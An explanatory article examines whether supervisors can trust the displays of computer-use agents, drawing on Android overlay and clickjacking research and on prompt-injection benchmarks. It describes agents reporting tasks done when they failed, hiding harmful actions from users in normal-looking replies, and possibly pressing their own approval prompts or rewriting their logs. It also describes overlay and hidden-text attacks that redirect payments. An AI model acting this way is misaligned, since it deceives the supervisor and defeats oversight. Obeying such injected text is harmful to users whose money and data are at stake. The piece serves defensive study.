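# Whether humans can trust what computer-use agents display during oversight

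## What a person supervising a computer-use agent sees

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking or typing, so it needs no special connection to the programs it uses. It can fill in forms, compare prices across shops or copy figures from one program to another. The supervisor is the person who watches the agent, approves its actions or reviews its work.

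A supervisor seldom knows first-hand what the agent did and relies instead on a set of displays: video of the agent's screen, screenshots, a list of steps, a question with two buttons, and a closing message. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of coding agents, which write and run programs, have moved from making each decision to overseeing the agent's execution. The evidence they need is scattered across messages, tool results and files. Supervisors of computer-use agents are in much the same position, with the added difficulty that much of their evidence consists of images of a screen.

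### How the agent sees and acts

The model inside an agent never operates the computer directly. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Computer use tool*, explains that a program around the model (the agent's software) sends it the task. The model replies with requests, such as to take a screenshot, click at certain coordinates or type some text. The software performs these actions on a desktop and returns the results, and the model requests more actions until it replies with only ordinary text. Google and OpenAI document the same loop for their models.

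The model works from screenshots, and it does not get one after every click. In Anthropic's version, one reply may contain several actions, which the agent's software runs in order, stopping at the first failure. A successful click returns a short text such as "OK", and the new screenshot usually comes at the end of the batch. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the result. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a script to control the interface, and one script can perform many actions between screenshots.

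*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, models the agent as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$. At step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ given its internal state $h_t$, an observation $o_t$, the user's goal $g$ and a set of constraints $c$. The policy doesn't take the software's true state as an input. The agent has only the observation, which may be out of date because a window can change after the screenshot. The observation also mixes material that differs greatly in trustworthiness, since ordinary page content and an attacker's text can arrive as pixels in the same image.

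### An invoice for £240

In a hypothetical case, a small firm asks its agent to pay a supplier's £240 invoice, which is attached to an email. The agent opens the invoice, reads the supplier's name, the account number and the amount, then goes to the bank's website and fills in the payment form. It stops there because the supervisor must approve the payment before the agent clicks the button that sends the money.

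The sequence is close to current practice. Google gives developers a sample instruction that has the model enter the recipient and the amount, then stop before the final "Send" button. OpenAI lists financial transactions among the actions that need a fresh confirmation immediately beforehand, so the firm's original request to pay the invoice would not count as approval. OpenAI also tells developers that the model's request to act "is not user permission". Some products do not carry out such tasks at all. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's remote browser cannot sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task that needs either one stops.

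### The five displays and who produces them

Four components contribute to what the supervisor sees. The application (here the bank's website) supplies content, and the operating system combines all open windows into one picture. The agent's software captures that picture, keeps records and draws its own panels, while the model writes sentences.

| Display | In the invoice case | Who produces it |
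|---|---|---|
| Live view | The bank's form as it fills up | The application supplies the content, the operating system assembles the picture, the agent's software relays it |
| Screenshots | Stills of the invoice and the completed form | The same three, with the agent's software choosing the moment and storing the file |
| Action log | "Typed 240.00 in the amount field" | The agent's software records the action; the model often writes the description |
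| Confirmation prompt | "Pay £240 to this account?" | The agent's software usually draws it; the words may come from the model, a separate safety system or the agent's software |
| Final report | "I have paid the invoice" | The model |

All five appear together in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system used for a series of user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Other products offer some of them. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven agents and also lists plans and previews of the next step, which a designer can show as text or as a mark on the button the agent is about to click. A written plan or preview deserves about the same trust as a log entry, since it is much the same kind of description, but of actions the agent has not yet taken.

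The great advantage of the live view and the screenshots is that the model does not write them. However, they reproduce whatever is on the screen, even when it is wrong. If another program draws a window on top of the bank's page (an overlay), the picture includes that window too. The supervisor also does not necessarily see what the model saw, since a live picture runs continuously while the model gets stills. Capture can also fail, and OpenAI lists as a known fault that the final screenshot may appear blank although the task finished. A live view helps only a person who is watching it, and ChatGPT's remote browser can continue after the user has left the conversation. For ChatGPT agent, a related product, OpenAI describes a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites.

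Action logs look more uniform than they are, because one entry may combine a fact that the agent's software recorded, such as a click at certain coordinates, with narration, the agent's own description of what it is doing or has done. Google's current models attach an "intent" to every action, a sentence such as "Click the search box to type the destination", and Google's sample code prints that sentence beside the action's name. The sentence is much easier to understand than the coordinates, but less reliable because it is only the model's account. Google advises developers to log both the actions the model suggested and the actions the software finally executed, which at least makes any difference between them visible. Status labels can also be misread, since a call marked "completed" in OpenAI's interface is one that the model has finished writing but the agent's software has not yet executed.

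Confirmation prompts ask the supervisor to allow or refuse an action before it happens, so somebody must first decide which actions need one. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's system, describes a scheme in which developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labelled irreversible and always brings a prompt, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model classifies each case. That model would therefore determine whether the supervisor gets a prompt before the click that sends the £240. Google also uses a separate safety system, which can allow an action, block it or require confirmation, and which supplies the explanation shown to the user. In Google's own example, the full explanation is "Must check check-box". A supervisor could not sensibly approve a payment based on an explanation like that. ChatGPT Agent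 can also go ahead in some cases when the user gives no feedback, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an independent catalogue of agents.

The agent's final report is the easiest display to read but the furthest removed from what happened. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome "instead of relying only on the model's final answer", and its sample programs do this. In one, the model fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and the program checks the finished page for the words "Badge ready: Mira" before printing the model's answer. For the invoice, the equivalent check is to look up the payment in the bank's own list of transactions.

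### Three ways a display becomes false

Some displays are false by mistake. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for several tasks, including putting a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. Final reports can also be wrong by mistake. In six attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one.

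Outsiders can also make a display false, usually through prompt injection: text or images that the agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in webpages or images, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI's examples of such material include extra instructions on a page, interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system, and content that urges the agent to ignore earlier instructions. Anthropic and Google both offer automatic scanning of screenshots for prompt injection. Anthropic scans unless the customer opts out, and if the scan flags something, the model is prompted to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Google scans only if the developer turns the feature on, and it blocks the action if it detects an injection.

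An attacker can put false data on the screen without injecting any instructions. Suppose a thief sends the firm a forged invoice with the thief's own account number. The agent correctly treats the number as data, but the data are false. A detector that looks for injected instructions will miss the forgery because the invoice contains none.

The remaining source is the agent's own conduct. Without any tampering or misreading of the screen, the agent has the relevant facts in its inputs but gives an account that is false or leaves out what matters. It might report an invoice as paid after the bank has shown an error, or produce a file as proof of a payment that never went through. This is hard to distinguish from honest error, because the supervisor reads the same sentence whether the model wrongly assumed its click worked, as Anthropic describes, or saw the error message and reported success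 anyway. Undisclosed choices can be similarly hard to classify. Sun and colleagues drew part of their test material from real coding sessions in which a user objected to a consequential decision that the agent had made by itself. Those sessions are evidence that agents make important choices users did not want, which is a weaker finding than that agents misreport those choices.

Which cross-checks work depends on the source of the false information. An accidental error usually affects only one display, which is why a glance at the browser would have revealed the missing cart item. An outsider who controls the page corrupts the live view, the screenshots and the model's narration together, because the model read the same page. Comparing these displays then gives the supervisor false reassurance. If the agent itself is misbehaving, the supervisor can't trust anything the agent can write but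 can still rely on the bank's page.

### The argument to test

Put together, these points suggest an argument about when a display protects the supervisor. It does so only if:

1. the screen the agent read was genuine;
2. the prompt matches the action that follows approval;
3. nothing untrusted can alter or answer the prompt;
4. later evidence comes from a record the agent cannot edit;
5. the person notices and understands.

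Conditions 1 to 3 serve approval in advance, while the supervisor can still stop the £240. It is hard to ensure that the action matches the prompt, because time passes between them. Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to check before each action in a batch, since one batch can complete a whole multi-step operation. A sample program from OpenAI checks again, just before clicking, that the approved control is still under the pointer, because the page may have changed. Condition 3 raises a problem specific to these agents, because they operate the mouse. If the prompt appears on the desktop that the agent controls, the agent may be able to press "Approve" itself.

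Condition 4 matters for review after the money has gone, when the supervisor can only discover the fault and try to undo it. Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses the computer tool alongside a text editor and a command line. An agent with those tools can rewrite its own log if the log is in a folder they can reach. Condition 1 also has some bearing on review, because if the screen was fake, even an accurate record will show what the fake screen displayed.

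Condition 5 applies at both times. Sun and colleagues borrow an account of "situation awareness" from research on automation. It consists of noticing what happened, understanding its significance and anticipating what may follow. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a more practical list to check before confirming: the website and recipient, the details of the item or service, any price or account changes, and the proposed action. For the invoice, the recipient matters most, because a supervisor who checks only the amount will approve a £240 payment to any recipient.

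The argument as written is slightly too strict, because a strong condition 2 can make up for a failure of condition 1. Suppose injected text on a page has led the agent to enter a stranger's account number. If the model writes the prompt, the prompt may read "Pay the supplier's invoice for £240?", and the supervisor has no reason to refuse. A mediator, a component outside the agent that intercepts an action and describes it to the supervisor, can instead take the account name and number from the payment the bank is about to receive. The supervisor then sees a stranger's name and can refuse the payment, even though the agent read a false screen.

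An accurate prompt can make up for a false screen only if two conditions hold. The mediator must take its facts from the action itself, because a mediator that reads the same false screen will repeat the error. The supervisor must also know the right account from another source, such as last month's payment or a telephone call. With the forged invoice, an accurate prompt shows the thief's account number, which matches the invoice, so only outside knowledge reveals the fraud. Genuine screens cannot make up for a prompt that describes one payment when the agent's software sends another.

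## Deceptive overlays on phones and the defences against them

Researchers studied false screens, mostly on websites and Android phones, for years before computer-use agents became common. In their work, a person rather than an agent looks at the screen and taps it, and a hostile program or page tries to make the tap do something the person did not intend.

Suppose the owner of the small firm pays the £240 invoice by hand, using the bank's app on a phone. A malicious program on the same phone could draw an overlay, a window on top of the bank's app, that covers a stranger's name with the supplier's. The owner would then believe that the bank's app was showing the supplier's name.

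In clickjacking, also called tapjacking on phones, the attacker covers a button or changes what surrounds it so that the owner misunderstands what a tap will do. For example, a tap that seems to close an advertisement lands on the bank's "Pay" button. A hostile program can also imitate another app's screen, such as the bank's login page, so that the owner types the password into the copy, believing that the bank's app is asking for it.

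These deceptions often occur together, but none requires the others. Some overlays, such as a chat bubble floating over a map, are not deceptive. Clickjacking needs no overlay if the attacker can move a button at the last moment, and a program can imitate a login page by opening its own full screen. Banning overlays would therefore still leave both attacks possible.

### Why phones are exposed

A browser shows a website's address in a bar that the page cannot draw on. *What the App is That?* (Bianchi, Corbetta and colleagues, 2015) points out that Android had nothing similar for apps. Users recognised the app on screen only by its appearance, which any other program could copy. An app fills nearly all of a small screen, and a full-screen app also covers the system's navigation buttons and can draw fake ones in their place.

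Names and icons were little help in telling apps apart. When Bianchi and colleagues searched Google's app store for the game "2048", they got dozens of apps with very similar names and icons, and the version by the game's inventor came fifth. Some desktop systems mark trusted windows with special borders or reserve a key combination for them. The researchers thought a phone had too little space and too few controls to do either unobtrusively.

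Several programs can also draw on the screen at once, often for good reasons. Music players keep their controls in view, and password managers offer to fill in login forms. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) found that 454 of 4,455 leading Android apps, about 10%, requested the right to draw over other apps. A complete ban on overlays would have broken these features.

Apple's iOS does not let one app draw a window over another, according to Codename One, a company that makes tools for app developers. Exposure to overlays therefore comes from Android's design and is not common to all phones.

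Even when overlays are banned, users can't be sure which program is asking. Patsakis and Alepis (2018) describe earlier research in *Knock-Knock* in which forged notifications imitated other apps on Android, iOS and BlackBerry. They argue that notifications are a special problem because they arrive while the person is doing something else. Someone using an app can reasonably assume that new content on the screen comes from that app, but someone who receives a notification can't, and needs another way to verify the sender.

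### Visual and temporal integrity

*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) explains more exactly how users are tricked into clicks they did not intend. Its examples come from web browsers, but the analysis applies to any system in which programs that must be protected from each other share a display. The paper attributes clickjacking to a loss of context, which can happen in two ways.

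Visual integrity means that the user sees the target as it really is. The control must be fully visible, and so must the pointer, because a page can hide the real pointer and draw a false one elsewhere. An attacker who covers the recipient and amount on a payment form breaks visual integrity even if the "Pay" button stays visible, because the user would press the real button for the wrong payment.

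Temporal integrity means that the target does not change between the decision and the click. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to a visual change, so a sensitive button that appears under a finger already moving down can receive a tap meant for something else, even though the display was accurate when the finger landed. Huang and colleagues compare this to a common programming fault in which a program checks a condition but acts after the condition has changed. In clickjacking, the person does the checking.

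Neither concept covers ordinary persuasion. If a page surrounds an unaltered "Like" button with photographs from a charity, visitors may misunderstand what they are endorsing. Rules about displays can't prevent this, because both the button and the pointer appear as they really are.

Huang and colleagues designed InContext, a defence in which a website marks its sensitive controls and the browser protects them. When the user clicks a marked control, the browser compares a screenshot of that area with a fresh image of the control drawn on its own, and cancels the click if the two differ. This check added about 31 milliseconds in the slowest case. The browser also refuses clicks until the control has been visible and still for a set time, so that the user has time to see what they are clicking.

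The team tested simulated attacks and defences on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants received 25 cents for what looked like a simple interactive task, and learned about the attack only afterwards. The analysis covers 2,064 people, randomly assigned to 27 groups.

| What participants met | Deceived without a defence | Deceived with a defence |
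|---|---|---|
| A false pointer, while the real one was over a button granting camera access | 31 of 72 | 3 of 72 when the screen around the button froze |
| A window granting access to private data, which appeared in the middle of a double-click | 43 of 90 | 2 of 91 with a delay of a quarter of a second; 0 of 88 when the pointer had to enter the window afresh |
| A "Like" button that appeared during a fast clicking game with a false pointer | 78 of 84 | 3 of 73 with several defences, including a half-second delay after the pointer reached the button |

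The camera result is about as good as a defence could achieve, because 4 of 68 people clicked the same button when there was no deception. The double-click result is strong evidence that even a very short delay can prevent most accidental approvals.

The game's results are harder to interpret because its earlier buttons had encouraged players to click without reading. When the "Like" button simply appeared as the next target, with no trickery, 83 of 84 people clicked it. The researchers therefore counted only players who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button, assuming that those who moved away and came back had noticed it. By that measure the defences worked very well. However, 45 of the 73 protected players eventually clicked the button, so the defences did much less to stop people who had seen it.

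The researchers had also hoped to identify unknowing clicks with a questionnaire, but the answers were unreliable. Some participants denied clicking a button even though the logs showed that they had moved the mouse around it for several seconds and then clicked it. People's accounts of what they noticed should therefore carry less weight than logs of their behaviour.

Phones have no pointer to fake, so visual integrity on a touchscreen mostly concerns the target. The delay is still useful on phones, and Huang and colleagues expected touch devices to need one.

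### When one program controls both the picture and the input

Fratantonio and colleagues studied a more powerful attack, in which a hostile program controls both what the user sees and what the user enters. A program with only one of these abilities tends to be noticed, because it either changes the display but can't respond properly when the user types or taps, or enters taps but can't hide their results. A program with both can respond as the user expects and hide its own actions behind a convincing screen. The team called this complete control of the "feedback loop" between the user and the display.

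To test whether people would notice an attack, researchers gave 20 participants a phone and asked them to follow a short tutorial and log in to Facebook with a test account. Each participant did both tasks twice, once with an attack and once without, in random order. Nobody suspected an attack, even though everyone could compare the two versions. Two people saw graphical glitches during the login, caused by faults in the prototype, but neither understood what they meant. Even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and let participants explore the phone freely, nobody worked out what had happened.

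Twenty people is a small sample. If one user in ten would notice such an attack, there is about a 12% chance that a group this size would include none of them. The participants were also using a borrowed phone and somebody else's password, so they had little reason to be careful. Even so, the study is good evidence against relying on users to notice eventually. The attacks were specific to Android as it was in 2017, but the reasoning about an attacker who controls both what the screen shows and the user's input does not depend on the version.

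### An indicator that names the app

To give users the information they lacked, Bianchi and colleagues modified Android's navigation bar to display a lock and the name of the company behind the app in the foreground. The system checked the name against the kind of certificate that banks use for their websites. If another program was drawing over the app, the lock turned yellow and appeared half open. The researchers chose to warn about overlays rather than ban them because popular apps had legitimate uses for them.

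A full-screen app could still draw a false navigation bar, so the indicator included a small picture that the user had chosen from a hundred. Other apps could not read the user's choice, and the system left the picture out of screenshots, so an attacker would have to guess it.

The researchers tested the indicator with 308 people, who used a simulated phone in their browsers. Each person opened the Facebook app four times and said each time whether it was the original. It was the original two times. Another time it was a perfect copy of the login screen with no indicator, and the remaining time it was a full-screen copy with a forged indicator showing the wrong picture. On ordinary Android, which has no indicator, the two copies looked identical.

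| Correct answers | Ordinary Android (99 people) | Indicator (93 people) | Indicator, with an explanation and a warning of attacks (116 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without an indicator | 19% | 65% | 69% |
| Full-screen copy with a forged indicator | 17% | 76% | 74% |
| Genuine app, both times | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| All four | 2% | 54% | 57% |

The indicator clearly helped, and it did not make people more suspicious of the genuine app. But nearly half of those who had it still made at least one mistake, and a third missed the copy they could detect only by noticing that the indicator was missing. The explanation produced no statistically significant improvement.

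The indicator would probably perform worse in ordinary use, because participants had chosen their picture minutes earlier and the researchers asked them directly whether the app was genuine. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the picture may have made people more alert, and that the effect might differ over a long period. Other researchers later found weaknesses that let an ordinary app bypass the indicator altogether. The study is still a good test of the idea, but it doesn't prove that a name and a picture are enough to protect a payment.

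### Android's current defences

Google now gives developers several protections, most of which an app must turn on for its own screens. Some protect the tap, others the picture or the data, so a banking app would need more than one.

On its Android Developers site, Google advises developers to have the system ignore taps that pass through another app's window before reaching a button. This protects a button that an overlay covers completely, but it doesn't help when an overlay shows the phone's owner a false recipient and leaves the "Pay" button uncovered, because the tap then passes through no other window. Google calls this partial occlusion and warns that Android has no default protection against it. Developers have to write a further check that rejects taps whenever another window covers part of the screen. Bianchi and colleagues noted that filtering taps can also stop a bank's app from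 working for someone who uses a harmless screen-dimming program.

Since Android 6, Android has also required users to explicitly grant an app the right to draw over other apps. In 2017, however, Fratantonio and colleagues found that apps from Google's own store received this right automatically. Even a deliberate grant is very broad, because a user who wants a messaging app's chat bubbles has to let that app draw over every other app, including the bank's. Apps could also draw over others using brief pop-up messages, which did not require this right. Android 12 finished closing that route to apps in the background.

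Android 12 and later also let an app hide other programs' overlays while its own screen is showing. For the invoice, this is better than filtering taps because it protects the recipient and the amount as well as the button. It can't help against an imitation, because the bank's app can't control another program's screen.

An Android app can mark a window as secure, which keeps its contents out of screenshots and screen recordings. This hides a balance or password from a program that is capturing the screen, but it does not make what the user sees any more trustworthy.

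The newest changes concern accessibility services, which read the screen and operate controls for people with disabilities. Other apps have long used them too. Fratantonio and colleagues found 24 apps that used these services among the 4,455 they studied, and none was purely for people with disabilities. An app with this access can read a payment screen and press its buttons, so the user's decision to grant it matters a great deal.

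*Enhancing Android security*, a December 2025 post from Android Developers, explains that Android 16 lets developers mark part of a screen as sensitive. Apps with accessibility access then cannot read or operate that part unless they have declared themselves accessibility tools, and Google's store rejects apps that declare this falsely. Screens that already filter out taps made while another app covers them get the protection automatically, so it should spread much faster than if each developer had to discover the option.

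A test version of Android 17 went further in March 2026, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*. If the user turns on Advanced Protection, an optional security mode, Android blocks apps that are not accessibility tools from using accessibility services. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google counts screen readers and switch, voice and Braille input as accessibility tools, but not assistants, automation tools or password managers. Google's list of changes in Android 17, also on Android Developers, includes Advanced Protection but no change specific to overlays.

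Several of these measures resemble what Fratantonio and colleagues proposed in 2017. They wanted developers to mark sensitive controls and the system to stop other apps from drawing over or operating them. To protect the user's judgement, they also proposed that the system refuse input if anything had covered a sensitive control in the past few seconds, and that apps needing to show something on top use a standard pop-up that named the app responsible.

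Defences against overlays are necessary, but a hostile app can also deceive people about what they are tapping without using an overlay. Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *TapTrap*. They found 76.3% of 99,705 apps vulnerable, but no sign that anybody had used the technique in practice. All 20 participants in their user study missed at least one variant of the attack.

### What carries over to agents

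A computer-use agent, like a phone user, can trust a display only to the extent that the system limits which programs can draw on it. If any program on the agent's desktop can draw over a bank's page, an overlay may mislead both the agent and its supervisor. A secure connection to the bank does not prevent this, because the overlay changes the display after the page has arrived.

Confirmation prompts also have the same problem that Patsakis and Alepis found in notifications. A supervisor may receive a prompt while doing other work, and has to tell whether it came from the agent's software or from a web page imitating it. A fixed style is not enough, because any program that can draw freely can copy it. A secret picture like the one in Bianchi and colleagues' study would help only if the system kept it out of the agent's screenshots.

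The comparison fails because the agent is an authorised operator. Android's defences are meant to stop a program from drawing, reading or tapping where it should not, but the owner of the firm has given the agent access so that it can read the bank's page and press its buttons. The agent can click "Pay" on the bank's genuine page with no overlay involved, so filtering covered taps and hiding overlays would both let a mistaken payment through. An indicator in the navigation bar would correctly display the bank's name even while the agent entered the wrong account number.

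Limits on accessibility services affect agents regardless of how they behave. A phone agent that depends on those services would lose them under Advanced Protection, because Google does not count assistants or automation tools as accessibility tools. A bank can be more selective by marking only its payment screen as sensitive. The agent could then do the preparatory work elsewhere in the app, but the owner would have to press "Pay".

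If a bank blocks screenshots of its payment screen, an agent that works from screenshots can't read the recipient's name, and neither can a supervisor relying on the same screenshots. The owner would have to check the payment on the phone itself, or on a confirmation screen that the agent can't draw or answer.

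## Hostile screens that mislead the agent

A false screen can mislead a computer-use agent just as it can mislead a phone's owner. But the agent also has a supervisor, so the first condition in the argument, that the screen the agent read was genuine, can fail in two ways. The screen may be false for everyone, or it may look normal to the supervisor while the agent reads something else.

### What reaches the agent and what reaches the person

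*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary phone apps with agents that operate a phone. An ordinary app relies on a person to look at the screen, interpret it and tap, so anything the person can't see has no effect. An agent's software captures the screen image directly, and the model processes all of it.

Some agents receive only screenshots, some receive a structured list of interface elements with the text and position of each button and field, and some receive both. An agent with only a screenshot usually specifies a point to tap, while an agent with a list can specify the element itself.

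A person looking at a physical display sees only what they can make out and happen to notice. Text can be too faint for a person to notice but still readable to a model. A phone's rounded corners hide small parts of the picture that a rectangular screenshot includes. A web page's code can also contain text that the browser never displays, and an agent that reads the code may find it. A live view doesn't remove these differences, because a supervisor who receives the same pixels as the agent still can't make out the faint text.

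People sometimes see more than the agent does, as when a bank blocks screenshots of its payment screen.

| During the invoice payment | What the agent takes in | What the supervisor takes in |
|---|---|---|
| The page contains faint text giving another account number | Readable text, which it may treat as an instruction | A page that looks normal |
| An overlay covers a stranger's name with the supplier's | The supplier's name | The supplier's name |
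| The bank blocks screenshots of the payment screen | A blank picture | The payment, but only on the phone itself |
| A window opens after the agent's latest screenshot | The old screen | The new window, if the supervisor is watching |

The supervisor can't see the faint text that made the agent choose a different account number, but can see the number once the agent has typed it into the form. The overlay is worse because it misleads the agent and the supervisor in the same way. An agent that reads a structured list from the bank's app might still find the stranger's name there, so comparing the list with the screenshot could reveal the overlay.

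### The gap between looking and acting

The screen can change between an agent's last screenshot and its click, so a click at fixed coordinates lands on whatever is there by then. For example, if an agent tries to click "Save draft" on a bank's page just as a notice loads at the top and pushes everything down, the click may land on "Pay" instead. This can happen by accident, or an attacker who controls part of the screen can cause it.

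Huang and colleagues found that a short delay prevented most accidental clicks by people, who use the time to notice that something has changed. A delay alone doesn't help an agent, because it sees nothing between screenshots. The agent needs to take a new screenshot, or its software needs to check that the target is still in place. The time between screenshot and action is also longer when the model requests several actions at once, since the later ones rely on a screenshot taken before the earlier ones changed the screen.

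Zhang and colleagues propose that the agent's software compare the app in the foreground before and after each action. If an unexpected app has appeared, the software should take a new screenshot and have the model reconsider. Developers can also list the apps that a task should involve, which for the invoice would be the email program and the bank. The comparison could reveal that another program had opened an imitation of the bank's login page, but it would miss a button that moved within the bank's own app or an overlay that left that app in the foreground. A check after the click would also come too late to stop a payment.

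### False windows and messages on phones

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested what agents do when something deceptive appears in the middle of a task. The agents used 14 real apps, including Gmail and Booking, on Android phones simulated on a computer. At a chosen moment, such as just before the agent entered sensitive data, a helper program displayed a deceptive window or a false text message. Some cases led the agent to an imitation website. A language model then judged the outcome from the agent's actions and the screens the agent had received.

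Of the benchmark's 110 cases, 75 use these overlays and false messages, 24 test whether the agent refuses a harmful request from its own user, and 11 test whether it mishandles sensitive information already on the phone.

The main measure, the vulnerability rate, leaves out cases in which the agent failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. Otherwise an agent too clumsy to follow the attacker's instructions would look secure. The formula is

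$$V = \frac{F + P}{N - B}$$

where $F$ is the number of attacks that succeeded fully, $P$ the number that succeeded partly, $N$ the total number of cases and $B$ the number of unrelated failures. For GPT-5, 6 attacks succeeded fully and 6 partly, and the agent failed 37 cases by itself. Its rate is therefore 12 out of 73, or 16.4%.

| Model | Tasks completed | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 16.4% |
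| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% | 55.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model trained to operate screens | 26.4% | 56.3% |

These rates include 35 cases with no hostile window or message. The rates for hostile screens alone are probably higher, because overlays and false messages were the most effective kind of attack in the benchmark.

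GPT-5's result shows that an agent can be both more capable and harder to deceive. But capability alone does not protect an agent from deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest unrelated failures and was still vulnerable in 40% of the remaining cases.

Having the agent review its own work reduced the rate slightly, from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for a preview version of GPT-5. Extra reasoning before acting did not help. Gemini's rate stayed at 40%, and Claude's rose from 55.1% to 60%. Each rate is based on fewer than a hundred cases, so changes of this size may be due to chance. Self-review is also unlikely to help much, because an agent that checks its work against a false screen will find that everything matches.

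### Instructions in plain view

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that were visible to anyone looking at the screen. They built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email program. In 306 cases, a pop-up, chat message or email contained instructions unrelated to the user's request. An agent that followed them would send private information to an outsider, change something on the computer without permission, or both.

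The researchers tested two Claude models with access to a full computer and six models that worked only in a browser. Three language models voted on whether each agent attempted the harmful task and whether it completed it. Their majority verdict on completion agreed with human judges 95% of the time. This table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs, for four of the eight agents.

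| Site | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | GPT-5, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | 0% | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Messaging | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the whole-computer columns to Anthropic's training against prompt injection and to protections in its agent software. The browser software had no such protections. This probably explains part of the difference, but the two groups of agents also faced different cases. On the messaging site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the browser, although only about 23 of the 306 cases used that site.

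The user's task made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 96.7% of cases when it was replying to emails, but in only 16.7% when it was summarising them. The researchers think this is because sending a message looks like a natural part of replying, so the injected instruction seems to belong. That makes the invoice a worrying case, because an agent about to make a payment would expect to see account numbers and payment instructions.

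Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions lowered the rate for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others.

### A competition in which the reply had to look normal

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to mislead 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

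Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as an email service, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved computer-use agents that worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, a user had already given the agent a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of the material the agent would read. For the computer-use scenarios, the researchers built simple websites, such as a booking system and a dashboard for moderators, and put the participant's text in a sidebar, an advertisement or a similar place.

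The harmful action was always related to the task. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. After reading a marketing email written by the attacker, the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and gave the user a normal-looking summary that left that message out.

The competition also tested the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues argue that users tend to read only the final response, and that the logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect properly. A user can object if the reply mentions that the agent followed an attacker's instruction, but will probably accept the result if it doesn't.

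Most scenarios therefore had two tests. A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and an automated judge scored the reply for signs of the attack or of what the agent had done. In some scenarios, the reply also had to mislead the user about the agent's actions. Seven of the 41 scenarios tested only the action, so not every counted success involved concealment.

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases the reply passed too. The overall attack success rate was therefore 8.5%, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, because it seldom took the harmful action and only 23.7% of its replies passed when it did. After a harmful action, a supervisor would have had a fair chance of noticing something wrong in Opus's final report, but only about an even chance with Gemini's.

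| Kind of agent | Attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Coding | 2.51% | – | – |

The computer-use figure covers only ten of the thirteen models, because the other three could not process images. Results also varied widely around this average. Both the strongest and the weakest model in the competition were more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use, although tool use was the more vulnerable setting overall.

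Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants knew much more than a real attacker usually would. Participants could read the user's whole conversation with the agent and knew which action they had to cause. Someone who sends the firm a malicious invoice wouldn't know what the owner had asked for or which bank the agent would use. The rates also don't measure how often anyone attempts such an attack.

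In another respect, the rates understate what a skilled and patient attacker could do, because they count every attempt, including early experiments and beginners' efforts. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though its success rate per attempt was only 0.5%. The agents also responded only once in each scenario, so participants could not adapt an attack over a longer exchange.

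The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a firm uses, and if a supervisor asks a second model to check the first, the same text may mislead both.

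### Newer models

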